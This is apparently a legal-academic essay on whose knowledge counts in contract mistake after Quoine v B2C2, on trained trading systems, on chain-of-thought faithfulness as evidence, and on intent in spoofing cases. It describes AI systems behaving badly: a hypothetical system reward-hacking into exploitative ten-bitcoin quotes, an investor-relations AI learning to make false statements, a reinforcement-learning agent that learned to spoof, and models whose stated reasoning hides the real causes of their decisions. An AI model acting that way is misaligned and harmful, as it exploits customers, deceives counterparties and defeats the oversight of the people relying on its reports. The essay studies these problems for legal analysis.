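This is a good answer to the test as Quoine had put it. Under that test, as the majority described it, the court would decide whether the parties would have agreed to the contract if they had known of the mistake, and hardly anyone would. Mance's test is narrower. A customer who pays a terrible price in a real panic gets no relief, because a reasonable trader would see a panic and not an error. Mance also wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and denied that people who trade by program accept whatever it does.

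The majority could point to Quoine's own terms, which made filled orders irreversible. Mance replied that a contract can nearly always provide for mistakes, and that judges developed the law of mistake for cases where the contract does not. But Quoine wrote the terms and could have included the right it was asking the court to grant.

### What the commentators added

In *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019), written between the trial and the appeal, Low and Mik complained that Thorley had confused knowledge with motive, although knowledge alone is normally enough. They thought that by examining at length whether Boonen had designed his program to profit from other people's errors, Thorley had turned unilateral mistake into a weak version of deceit.

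They also thought that attributing knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer assumes the programmer could predict the future. The majority answered that knowing of the type of mistake is enough, but this deals with only part of the objection. Programmers include fallback prices because they cannot predict what will happen, and a programmer preparing for unknown events does not know that those events will be mistakes.

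Low and Mik illustrated the unfairness by reversing the roles in *Digilandmall*. Suppose a shop's employee offers the S$3,854 printer for S$66, and the buyer is a program written to order anything it can resell at a profit. Unlike the human buyers in 2003, the program has no suspicions, and its programmer was thinking of clearance sales. The shop would probably have to deliver under the programmer test, but it would not under Mance's test, because anyone who saw a new printer at that price would suspect an error, and anyone who knew the market would be sure of it. Low and Mik preferred the imaginary meeting that Thorley had rejected. In their view, someone who trades by program gives up the right to know when a contract forms but is still subject to the law of mistake.

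At paragraph 100, the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes Yeo and Farmer's idea of a continuing state of mind. The idea addresses the time between the last human contribution to B2C2's program and the later trades, when the customers' mistake had to exist. It would not have helped Quoine, because Boonen's belief, carried forward to April 2017, was that a sale at ten bitcoin might have an innocent cause.

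Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees that B2C2 should have won, but argues that the courts were wrong to consider only the programmer. As Cheong and Zou summarise the argument, a programmer is more like a lawyer acting for a client, and the court should focus on what the client knew. This matters most when a firm buys a ready-made program, because its programmer may never have heard of the exchange where the firm uses it. The majority did count the knowledge of the person running the program, but mainly to catch someone who learns of a mistake and lets the program continue. Dhanoa would first ask whether the party using the program had accepted the risk of what it might do, a question taken from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. In *Quoine*, the court would then have considered what the customers accepted when they let an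 exchange trade for them without warning.

Other academics are divided. According to Cheong and Zou, Alexander Loke thinks the majority were right in principle to confine the common-law rule to mistakes about terms. In *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms* (2020), Ooi and Soh argue that it may be impossible to prove knowledge of an error when certain kinds of software make the contract, and that Mance's approach may be a workable solution.

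In *Contracts Formed by Software* (2019), Vincent Ooi also proposes a compromise. Ooi argues that treating software as a mere tool is too harsh because doing so binds users to every malfunction. Ooi would make the party using the software bear the risk of its failure, except where it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Cheong and Zou report that Ooi considers this consistent with the decision in *Quoine*. Whether it is depends on when the mistake must be obvious, because the trades in *Quoine* looked absurd to everyone who saw them, but people saw them only after they had been completed.

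### The Law Commission's advice for English law

In November 2021, the Law Commission advised the UK government on smart legal contracts, which are binding contracts in which a computer program defines or performs some of the obligations. Its main conclusion, according to its *Smart contracts* page, was that existing law in England and Wales can accommodate them without a new statute, though judges may have to develop the common law gradually in places. According to the opening chapter of the advice, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *UK Smart Contracts* (2022), several respondents to the consultation thought Singapore particularly important, partly because of *Quoine*.

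Taylor Wessing (2022) reports that the Commission did not expect smart contracts to raise new legal issues about mistake. Norton Rose Fulbright notes an exception for contracts that computers agree on their own. For these, the Commission recommended that courts adapt the doctrine of unilateral mistake to clarify whose knowledge matters, over what period, and what type of knowledge is required. The *Quoine* majority had organised its reasoning around the same questions. The Commission's explanation that a program operates only on its programmer's instructions also supports the majority's answer.

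Mance's answer would be harder to adopt in England because it depends on an equitable remedy that English law may not have. An English judge who wanted the same result might have to extend the common law, which Mance refused to do.

Norton Rose Fulbright says that the Commission also considered how to undo a transaction on a ledger that nobody can alter, and suggested that a court could order an equal and opposite second transaction. Quoine did not need this remedy, because it kept customers' balances in its own database, but a court applying Mance's test to trades on a public blockchain might. When discussing which country's courts could hear a case, the Commission thought that a coder could be a party's legal agent, depending on the facts, but that a program could not. If the same is true in the law of mistake, agency would explain why a programmer's knowledge can count as the firm's.

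### Comparing the two tests

Under the programmer test, the *Quoine* trades stand because Boonen thought that a sale at ten bitcoin could happen without a mistake. A court applying Mance's test asks what a reasonable trader would conclude from the facts of that night: the order book was nearly empty, the exchange was buying at any price, and ether was far cheaper elsewhere. That trader would not conclude that somebody had chosen to pay 250 times the going rate. The trades are voidable, so B2C2 has to give up the bitcoin and gets its ether back.

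Suppose that Quoine's systems are working, but a fault in popular wallet software stops most people from moving their ether for a night. A dealer has promised to deliver 300 ether by midnight and will lose a contract worth 4,000 bitcoin if it fails. It orders ether at the best available price, and only B2C2's offer at ten bitcoin is left, so it pays 3,000 bitcoin. The dealer may regret the purchase when the fault clears, but it made no mistake, and the sale stands under both tests. Boonen had allowed for such extreme conditions, and a reasonable trader who knew of the shortage would see why somebody might pay so much.

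The majority's test offers more certainty in that almost every trade stands, so a firm can safely resell what it has bought. But the exceptions are hard for a customer to predict, because they depend on the private reasons of a programmer the customer has never met. Mance's test is also uncertain. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but three times the market rate on a volatile day is not. It is also unclear how much the imaginary trader knows. If the trader knows that the Quoter has failed, the error is obvious by assumption. Mance's references to "market circumstances" suggest that the trader should have to work it out from prices and trading conditions, as Boonen did.

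Mance's treatment of the windfall is more attractive. B2C2 had done nothing to earn the 3,080 bitcoin, and returning it would have left the company roughly where it began, apart from any loss on what it had resold. The best argument for letting B2C2 keep the bitcoin is that Pulsar could not pay, so much of the loss would probably fall on Quoine, whose carelessness caused the trades.

The majority's rule also gives exchanges a strong reason to maintain their systems, switch on their alarms and reserve a right to cancel obvious errors. Mance's rule weakens that incentive, although he would weigh serious fault against the exchange. But the majority's rule perversely gives programmers a reason to avoid studying how exchanges fail. Boonen benefited from never having thought about margin traders. A more careful programmer who studied such failures and wrote down what she learned would be creating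 evidence against her own firm, even if she only wanted to design a better safeguard. Under Mance's test she has no reason to avoid the subject. She can still include a fallback price to keep the program running and protect the firm in a real panic, and the firm loses only the chance to profit from obvious errors.

The facts that Mance's test requires are also easier to prove in most cases. A court can compare prices on other exchanges and hear from experienced traders, without having to decide why somebody changed a number in the code years before. Evidence like Boonen's email will probably be rarer in future, since a well-advised trader who finds an absurd profit will now call a lawyer before contacting the exchange. If she testifies that she suspected nothing, and the judge believes her, the court will have to decide whether it is enough that she should have realised something was wrong,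 which Mance left open.

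## Where the programmer test strains when behaviour is learned

In *Quoine* the judges could examine the reasons of the programmer, Boonen, because he had chosen the price of ten bitcoin himself. They justified looking at his state of mind on the ground that B2C2's program was deterministic. At paragraph 15 of its judgment, the Singapore Court of Appeal uses "deterministic" to mean both that the program gives the same output for the same input and that it lacks the capacity "to develop its own responses to varying conditions". The judges treated these as one property, which made no difference in that case because both were true of B2C2's program. But a system that acquires its behaviour by training can be deterministic in the first sense and not the second.

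### Determinism and human choice

Most modern trained systems are neural networks. A network takes in numbers that describe a situation, such as the market price and the volume of recent trades. It multiplies each by another number, called a weight, combines the results, and repeats the process through many layers until it produces an answer. The weights usually start at random, and training sets them by repeatedly running the network, scoring its answers, and shifting the weights slightly in whatever direction raises the score.

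In the simplest pricing network, the quote is a single weight multiplied by the market price. With ether at 0.04 bitcoin, a weight of 1.01 gives a quote 1% above the market, and a weight of 250 gives a quote of ten bitcoin. Anyone who opened the file could see the 250. A real network may have billions of weights, and no single one sets the price.

If training stops before the firm starts using the network, the weights stay fixed and the same order book always produces the same quote. Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, therefore does not count a fixed network as non-deterministic. Tan keeps that label for networks that go on adjusting their weights in use, which might quote 0.041 bitcoin on Monday and ten on Friday for an identical order book. Yet Tan also writes that every step a deterministic program takes goes back to a decision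 by its programmer. That was true of Boonen's code but is not true of a fixed network, because its programmer decided how to train it and not what it would answer.

Many AI models also involve chance. The language models behind most AI agents calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draw one at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can therefore give different outputs for the same input. Operators can often remove most of this variation by having the system always take the most probable option, and it would be strange if that setting determined whose knowledge counts in a contract dispute.

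Boonen could also have made his program quote either nine or ten bitcoin at random so that rivals could not predict its prices. The program would no longer have been deterministic, but he would have chosen both prices, and a court could still have asked him why.

| System | Same output for the same input? | Did a person choose the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Boonen's program | Yes | Yes |
| A program that picks at random between two written prices | No | Yes |
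| A trained network with fixed weights | Yes | No |
| A trained network that draws its output at random | No | No |
| A network that keeps learning in use | Not over time | No |

The programmer test requires a "yes" in the last column. If a court used the middle column, a firm with a fixed network could argue that *Quoine* applied to it, and then win because no programmer had thought about the price. A firm whose network kept learning would fall outside the decision, in what Tan calls a gap in the law.

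### A system that learns to ask for ten bitcoin

Suppose a trading firm wants software that will always offer ether for sale. It hires a contractor, which trains a developer's general model on a simulated exchange. The model is scored on profit, which is the price of each ether sold minus its market value of 0.04 bitcoin. The exchange rejects any quote above ten bitcoin.

When the order book is full, buyers go to the cheapest seller and high quotes earn nothing, so training pushes the system's price down towards the market. But the contractor built the simulation from records of real exchanges, in which the book is occasionally empty. A quote 1% above the market then always sells and earns 0.0004 bitcoin per ether. A quote of ten bitcoin sells only 1% of the time, but earns 9.96 bitcoin when it does. On average it earns 0.0996 bitcoin per ether, about 249 times as much as the lower quote,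 and it would still earn more on average if it sold only once in 24,000 attempts.

Early in training the system's quotes are almost random, so it sometimes quotes a price of ten bitcoin. When a buyer accepts one of those quotes, the score rises as much as it would from 24,900 ordinary sales, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high quotes on an empty order book more likely. The contractor sees a chart of rising profits. Nobody wrote an instruction to charge 250 times the market price or considered whether the system should.

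One night, when the real order book is empty, a customer who means to bid 0.10 bitcoin each for 100 ether types 10 instead, and pays 1,000 bitcoin for ether worth four bitcoin. Unlike the customers in *Quoine*, this customer is mistaken about the price itself, which is a term of the contract. The sale is void at common law if the firm actually knew of the mistake, so the case depends on whose knowledge counts as the firm's.

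### The programmer test applied to the learned quote

It is hard to say who the programmer is. The developer built a general model and may never have considered cryptocurrency. The contractor fine-tuned that model, training it further for a narrower job, and chose the score and the simulation. If the system were an AI agent built on a language model, an employee might also have told it in plain English to keep quoting at all times and make as much profit as possible. The trading firm put the system to work and is "the person running the algorithm" under paragraph 99. All of them contributed to the quote of ten bitcoin, but none of them chose it. Combining their knowledge would not help the customer either, because none of them had thought about that price.

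The majority considers what the programmer knew from the time of programming to the time of the contract. Professor Goh thought a programmer's knowledge was "most concretised" at the point of programming, which for Boonen was when he typed the number. The learned quote has no such moment, because it emerged from thousands of small adjustments during training. If the contractor retrains the system every month, the behaviour may disappear and come back. Extending the period does not solve this, since nobody had the relevant thought at any time between the first training run and the sale.

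Under paragraph 99, the court must also ask why the programmer made the software produce a particular output. Boonen could explain why he preferred ten over fifty. Here, the system quoted high because high quotes on an empty book had scored well in training, which is a cause of the quote but not anybody's reason for it. This also makes constructive knowledge harder to assess, because Thorley gave his hypothetical reasonable person Boonen's own reasons for the price, and here the programmer has no such reasons.

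A court can also describe the type of mistake broadly or narrowly. Everyone involved knew that customers sometimes make errors, but nobody foresaw a customer mistyping a bid while the order book was empty. Under the strict "only ever" wording, the firm can truthfully say it never knew there would be an offer at ten bitcoin.

The firm therefore keeps a profit of 996 bitcoin, and more easily than B2C2 kept its gain, because Boonen at least had to justify a price he had chosen. Low and Mik warned of an exemption for machine traders. The majority avoided it by looking to the programmer, but it returns when behaviour is learned.

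The training data might have contained the missing knowledge. If the contractor had looked at the records behind the 1% of successful high quotes, it might have found that every one of those buyers had made an error. A programmer who read those records and wrote a rule to profit from the errors would fail the test, but a contractor that trained a system on the records without reading them would pass, even though the system would do the same thing.

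### What the judges and the Law Commission left open

In his judgment for the Singapore High Court (2019), Thorley expected the law to develop further once a case arose about a computer with "a mind of its own". He also quoted Lord Briggs's remark, in a British patent case, about a manufacturer whose factory is staffed entirely by robots. Briggs said that if the law protects a process only when someone uses it for a particular purpose, a court must find a purpose somewhere. Courts already identify the governing mind of a corporation, and Briggs had no doubt they could do the same for robots, though he did not explain how.

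The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper gives a harder example, in which a company uses an AI system to handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them, and no employee checks the messages. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to persuade someone to enter certain agreements. The Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements, but thinks it may be hard to prove that the company knew they were false, because nobody there was aware of any particular one. Recklessness may also be hard to prove if the company had not foreseen the risk, or had good grounds for thinking it very small. There might then be no crime, even though the false statements had led investors to sign.

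In negligence, which concerns careless harm, the same unpredictability may count against the company. The Commission imagines a well-tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The makers could not have predicted how the injury would happen, but they could have foreseen that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child, and negligence does not require them to foresee the exact mechanism. They might still escape liability by showing they had taken reasonable care. So a developer that says its system might do anything has admitted a foreseeable risk for the purposes of negligence, even though the same statement gives it a good explanation for knowing nothing when a claim depends on knowledge.

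The Commission does not assume that every such gap needs filling, since people also cause harm without anyone being liable. In a mistake case, though, the customer wants to undo the sale rather than punish the firm. Nobody on either side meant to make the sale at that price, and undoing it asks much less of a defendant who knew nothing than punishment would.

### Ways to repair the test

One option is to treat the choice of goal and training data as the programming. Thorley's reasoning supports this, because he picked the programmer as the person "responsible for causing it to work in the way it did", and here that description fits the contractor. A court could ask why the contractor scored the system on profit alone, why it included empty order books, and whether it considered penalising quotes far from the market. People made those decisions and probably wrote some of them down. A contractor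 that filled its simulation with typing errors so that the system would learn to exploit them would rightly fail the test.

An ordinary contractor that only wanted a profitable system is a harder case. It has probably heard of reward hacking, which the Law Commission describes as a system pursuing its goal in a way its developers did not intend. If that general awareness counted as knowledge of a customer's mistake, almost every firm with a trained trading system would know about almost every such mistake. Otherwise, the contractor knew nothing relevant. The customer could complain that the contractor should have penalised extreme quotes, but that is an accusation of carelessness, and in a passage of *Digilandmall* that Thorley quoted, the judges said that parties to a contract "do not owe a duty of care to each other".

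Courts could also count what testing and monitoring revealed to the people involved. This would change the law least, because paragraph 99 already covers someone who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running. Suppose an employee approves a system after reading a test report showing that it sets its selling price at ten bitcoin whenever the order book is empty. She then knows what Boonen knew when he wrote in his price, and a court can ask for her reasons as it asked for his. Like him, she may win by saying she thought somebody might pay ten bitcoin without having made a mistake. It would be hard for her to say that if the report showed that every buyer in the training records had mistyped their bid.

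Tests show how a system behaves only in the situations they include, so a test with no empty order books would not have revealed the high quote. If outputs are random, tests can miss behaviour even in the situations they include. A response that occurs on average once in a thousand runs has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand tests. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) advises that trained systems may need more extensive testing than other trading software, under conditions close to live trading, because programmers have not determined in advance everything the system will do.

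A firm that hardly tests its system will learn little about it, and the law should not reward it for that. Wilful blindness would not cover a firm that never suspected anything, but constructive knowledge could if courts asked what a reasonable operator's tests would have shown. Tan considers whether courts should broaden constructive knowledge and unconscionability for this reason, and wants to stop firms from using their systems' unpredictability to escape the law of mistake. However, constructive knowledge matters only in equity, so this would do little for a customer in England.

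Dhanoa's proposal to focus on the client rather than the programmer would make it much easier to decide whose mind to examine. The client, as deployer, is the party to the contract, and the customer can identify it without tracing the supply chain. But the deployer often knows the least about why the system behaves as it does, so the court may learn little about the error by examining what the deployer knew.

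Some recent writers would attribute more awareness to deployers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers know or ought to know that such harm can occur. In their view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot be a defence. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues similarly that if fabrication follows from how an AI system works, a lawyer who files cases the system invented cannot call the fabrication unimaginable.

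These are good arguments about carelessness and professional duty, but they do not apply easily to mistake. A deployer can expect its system to do something strange one day without knowing that a particular buyer has mistyped a bid. Blycha and colleagues also propose registering each AI agent to an identified legal person. Registration would let the customer identify whom to sue, but it would not establish what that person knew.

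The reasonable-trader test avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on why the seller's software asked for ten bitcoin. Any trader who saw someone pay 1,000 bitcoin for ether worth four, while other exchanges were trading normally, would conclude that the buyer had made an error. The result is the same whether a programmer wrote the price or training produced it, which seems right because the customer's loss and the firm's windfall are also the same. Ooi and Soh's concern that knowledge may be impossible to prove is much stronger for learned behaviour than for Boonen's code, and so is their case for Mance's approach.

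But Mance's test catches only errors that a human trader would recognise. A system might learn to detect small signs of a mistaken order, such as an unusual quantity, and charge those customers 2% more. Each sale would look ordinary to a reasonable trader, because the pattern appears only across thousands of sales. The programmer test would also fail unless somebody had studied the results. For a large and obvious error, Mance's test is still the best of these options, at least where courts accept the equitable remedy. Where an employee did notice the behaviour in time, the existing rule in paragraph 99 can deal with it.

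### Proving what the system did

Parties can dispute even whether a person or a machine chose a response. Simmons & Simmons report that in the English case *Tyndaris v VWM*, VWM hired Tyndaris, an investment manager based in Monaco, to run an investment account using AI, without human intervention. A supercomputer called K1 was supposed to predict market sentiment from news and social media. Live trading began in December 2017, and VWM lost about US$22 million, including US$20 million on 14 February 2018. Tyndaris sued for about US$3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

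The two sides disagreed about who set the stop-loss, the level at which the account would automatically close a losing position. According to the magazine Financial Advisor, the investor, Li, claimed that Tyndaris had told him K1 would set it each day by deep learning. Costa, who had dealt with Li, denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. A third man, Mattes, said in an interview that K1 was not designed to decide stop-losses. A court would have had to settle who set the stop-loss before it could consider what anyone knew or intended.

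Tyndaris and VWM settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so there was no judgment. A judgment might not have covered learned behaviour in much detail anyway, because VWM's counterclaim concerned what people at Tyndaris had said about K1, and a judge could have decided that without explaining any of K1's trades.

The customer who mistyped a bid would ideally have the order book at the moment of sale, the exact version of the weights, any random number the system used, the scoring rule, the training records and the test reports. With the first three, an expert could rerun the sale, then add a cheaper seller to the order book and see whether the quote fell. This would show what triggered the quote, but not that anyone knew about it. To show that, the customer would need more ordinary records, such as a log of who opened the test report and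 when.

This material may be hard to obtain. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a catch-22 in which a court may refuse access until the claimant shows why it is necessary, which the claimant cannot do without access. The contractor and the developer are not parties to the customer's claim, so they are better protected against having to disclose anything. The developer may also have updated or retired the model by the time of the trial.

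Cen and colleagues examined 24 American proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. One exception was a New Jersey case in which the defence could point to FST, a rival program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had uncovered a design choice that was missing from the published descriptions and overstated the likelihood of guilt. A description of how a contractor trains its trading systems could likewise be accurate and still give no hint of the ten-bitcoin quote.

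They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A customer who cannot inspect the weights might learn as much by running the model on thousands of order books, if someone has saved the model and the customer can pay for the computing. For the law of mistake, this may work better than reading the weights, because the court needs to know when the system quotes a price of ten bitcoin, not how each calculation contributes to that price.

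### Asking the system why

Many AI agents built on language models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, whereas the quoting system in the example produces only prices. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can be persuasive without being faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision. If an agent's log contains the words "the buyer has probably mistyped the price" a second before the sale, the entry looks like a confession but may not show why the agent went ahead.

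Researchers often plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained with rewards to reason mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. A log with no mention of a customer's mistake is therefore weak evidence that the mistake did not affect the decision.

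Models also leave causes that nobody planted out of their stated reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed this to the show's popularity. The paper identifies this as a case of a missing cause. A trading agent could similarly give a respectable commercial reason for a price it reached in some other way.

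*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. So a long calculation that the agent could not have completed without writing down the steps is better evidence than a sentence justifying a price. The review also cites work showing that models sometimes keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

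Under the programmer test, though, who read the text may matter more than whether it was faithful. If an employee sees the words "the buyer has probably mistyped the price" and lets the sale go ahead, she has been alerted to a possible mistake, even if those words had no effect on the agent's decision. If nobody reads them, they help the customer only if the law treats information in a company's systems as the company's knowledge.

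Questioning the model after the event is even less reliable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model produces its later account in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given and may never use the information that led to it. The account could therefore be a plausible story based on the answer alone. If it omits a known cause, the transcript cannot show whether the second computation ignored that cause or used it without mentioning it.

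A court should not be impressed by a model that readily admits fault, either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to explain their errors in judging an author's age. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only four of 603 sessions. One model often wrote about stereotyping, such as treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. The model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. A witness this frank about her own error would probably seem credible, but in this study frankness did not accompany better judgement.

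It is more useful to ask the system what change in the facts would have changed its decision, because an expert can test the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing changes that did alter their decisions. Prompting the models to work from a rationale made their answers more like human explanations but less faithful, so lawyers would have to phrase the question carefully. If a trading agent answers that it would have charged the market price had there been another seller, the expert can add one to the logged order book and run the saved model again. Since outputs and explanations both vary between runs, the expert should do this many times and give the court all the results.

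## Intent in market manipulation, from written code to learned strategies

To undo a trade under the law of mistake, a customer has to show what the other side knew. Market manipulation can be a crime, and American prosecutors usually have to prove what the trader intended. The best-known example is spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders she means to cancel.

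Suppose a trader owns 100 shares. She could sell them immediately for $10.00 each, but she wants $10.02. She offers them at that price, then adds an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99.

| Price | Orders before the false one | Orders after it |
|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | 100 for sale (hers) | 100 for sale (hers) |
| $10.01 | 200 for sale | 200 for sale |
| $10.00 | 300 wanted | 300 wanted |
| $9.99 | 200 wanted | 5,200 wanted |

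Buyers now seem to want 5,500 shares instead of 500. Trading programs that read the order book predict that the price will rise, so they buy the 200 shares at $10.01 and then hers at $10.02. A fraction of a second later she cancels the order for 5,000. She ran little risk of having to buy those shares, because anyone selling would have traded first with the buyers at $10.00. She has made an extra $2 at the expense of whoever paid $10.02. She can then reverse the trick to buy the shares back cheaply, and a program can repeat the cycle thousands of times a day.

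### Coscia and the decoy program

In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. The statute covers anyone who places an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia under this law, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), with an opinion by Judge Ripple.

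The opinion describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts at 32755, just above the market price, and placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Once his five contracts sold, he placed an order to buy five at 32750 and orders to sell 184 at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts, and his software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. In ten weeks of 2011 he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

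Coscia cannot have thought about each of those orders, so the prosecution relied on the design of his software. He had commissioned two programs from Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean provoking other traders' algorithms. The software cancelled a large order after a short time (usually milliseconds), as soon as part of it traded, or once the small order had traded in full. It had no such rules for cancelling the small orders. When the regulator asked Coscia about this difference before the prosecution, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

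His trading records supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was at most 2.6. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

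Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have traded with them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The judges replied that the crime depends on intent when placing the order. An honest trader may cancel because of something that happens later, but a spoofer never means to trade. That distinction is not entirely clear, because later events triggered Coscia's cancellations too. The important difference is that his software withdrew orders when they were about to be filled, while an honest trader withdraws an order when it stops being a good trade.

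The anti-spoofing law did not require the prosecution to prove that Coscia had moved the market. He was also convicted of fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Park testified about what Coscia had asked for. Under the programmer test in *Quoine*, Park's knowledge would have counted as well.

### Thakkar, who built the tool

Prosecutors did not charge Coscia's programmer, and later explained that he had not known of any planned wrongdoing, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). They did charge Jitesh Thakkar, the founder of Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois software company. Edge had built a tool for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. The Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, lists one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and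 two counts of spoofing, on 25 February and 8 March 2013.

The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), from a parallel civil case by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, explains how the tool worked. The exchange matched orders at the same price in order of arrival. A trader who increased an order's size lost her place in the queue, but one who reduced it did not. Edge's "Back-of-Book" function therefore cut Sarao's order by one contract and raised it by one whenever enough other orders had joined behind it, which sent it to the back again. If any part of the order traded, the function cancelled the rest.

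A trader who wants to buy has little reason to keep giving up her place in the queue. Edge wrote in its specification that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders, meaning he did not want anyone to trade with them.

At the trial in April 2019, Sarao testified for the government under a cooperation agreement. He was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to see what the software was for, but conceded that he alone had decided when to place and cancel orders and that the two men had never agreed to spoof. Edge had received about $24,000 for the work and no share of Sarao's profits. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy for lack of evidence of an agreement. The jury deadlocked 10–2 in Thakkar's favour on the spoofing counts, and the government dropped the case two weeks later, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

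The government had to prove that Thakkar aided and abetted Sarao. Before the verdict, Perkins Coie described this as showing that he "knew or had reason to know" of the spoofing, a standard that constructive knowledge would meet. Hartman's *Will "Aiding and Abetting" Claims Extend the Net of Spoofing Liability?* (2019) gives a stricter and better-supported standard. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rosemond*, a helper must know about the crime early enough to walk away and must intend to help it succeed. Sarao's belief that Thakkar should have "put two and two together" does not meet that standard. Most of the jurors were not persuaded, even though Thakkar had served on a CFTC advisory subcommittee that discussed spoofing.

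In the civil case, by contrast, Edge accepted an order finding that it had known of Sarao's plan and willfully helped him, though it neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to give up the $24,200 it had earned and pay a penalty, for a total of $72,600, and the claims against Thakkar himself ended for good (Rosen, 2020). Because Edge settled, no court tested the evidence of what it knew.

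Both cases involved software designed to avoid trading. The design was strong evidence against Coscia, who had asked for it and profited from it. It was much weaker evidence against Thakkar, because a programmer can build a strange feature for a customer without working out why the customer wants it. When a system learns its strategy, a prosecutor may have no specification or instructions to show the jury.

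### Intent, recklessness and effect

The US anti-spoofing law requires specific intent, so neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. Under CFTC guidance quoted in Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation". However, the CFTC's separate rule against deceptive schemes, Rule 180.1, covers anyone who acts "intentionally or recklessly". Recklessness there means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. The Edge order found violations of both the anti-spoofing law and Rule 180.1.

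The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014), by contrast, includes a definition of manipulation that does not mention intent. Under Article 12, an order can be manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. A trader can escape liability by showing both that she had legitimate reasons and that she followed a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. Other parts of the article do depend on state of mind. For example, someone who spreads false information is liable only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. A separate EU directive covers criminal penalties, which it requires of member states only for serious cases of intentional manipulation.

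| Rule | State of mind | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-spoofing law | Intent to cancel, at the time of placing the order | None required |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | None required if the trader used or attempted a deceptive scheme |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, misleading orders | None in the definition, though reasons matter to the defence | A false or misleading signal, or the likelihood of one |

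The trader with 100 shares would break the European rule if she traded in the EU. The two American rules cover futures and other commodity contracts, not company shares, but she would break both if she used the same trick with futures. Suppose instead that she really wants 5,000 more shares at $9.99, but cancels the order when the company announces bad results. Even with futures, this would not be spoofing under the American definition, because she meant to buy when she placed the order. Under the European rule, she has a good argument that the order gave a true signal, since she did want 5,000 shares at the time.

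State of mind can still matter under the European rule. An order signals that somebody is willing to trade, and it may be impossible to tell whether a human trader's signal is false without considering what she wanted. With software, investigators can look at behaviour instead. If a system withdraws its large orders whenever they are about to trade, those orders are not genuine offers, whatever anybody at the firm was thinking.

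### Trading systems that found manipulation by themselves

Byrd tested whether a system trained only to make money would learn to spoof. The system used reinforcement learning, trying different actions and coming to favour those that earned rewards. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, including ten high-frequency programs that predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders. The system could buy immediately, sell, place buy orders slightly below the market price, or cancel them. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

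After ten simulated days of training, a version placing orders for 2,500 shares made an average of $61,764 a day. A version that could not place waiting orders or cancel them made $405. The high-frequency programs' average daily loss rose from $1,776 to $756,587. Other traders gained a little, presumably because those programs had been exploiting them. Byrd also used a detector trained on a hand-written spoofing program to score behaviour from 0 to 1. The profit-seeking system scored 0.755 on average, close to the 0.842 of a policy Byrd wrote to spoof. The restricted version scored almost zero.

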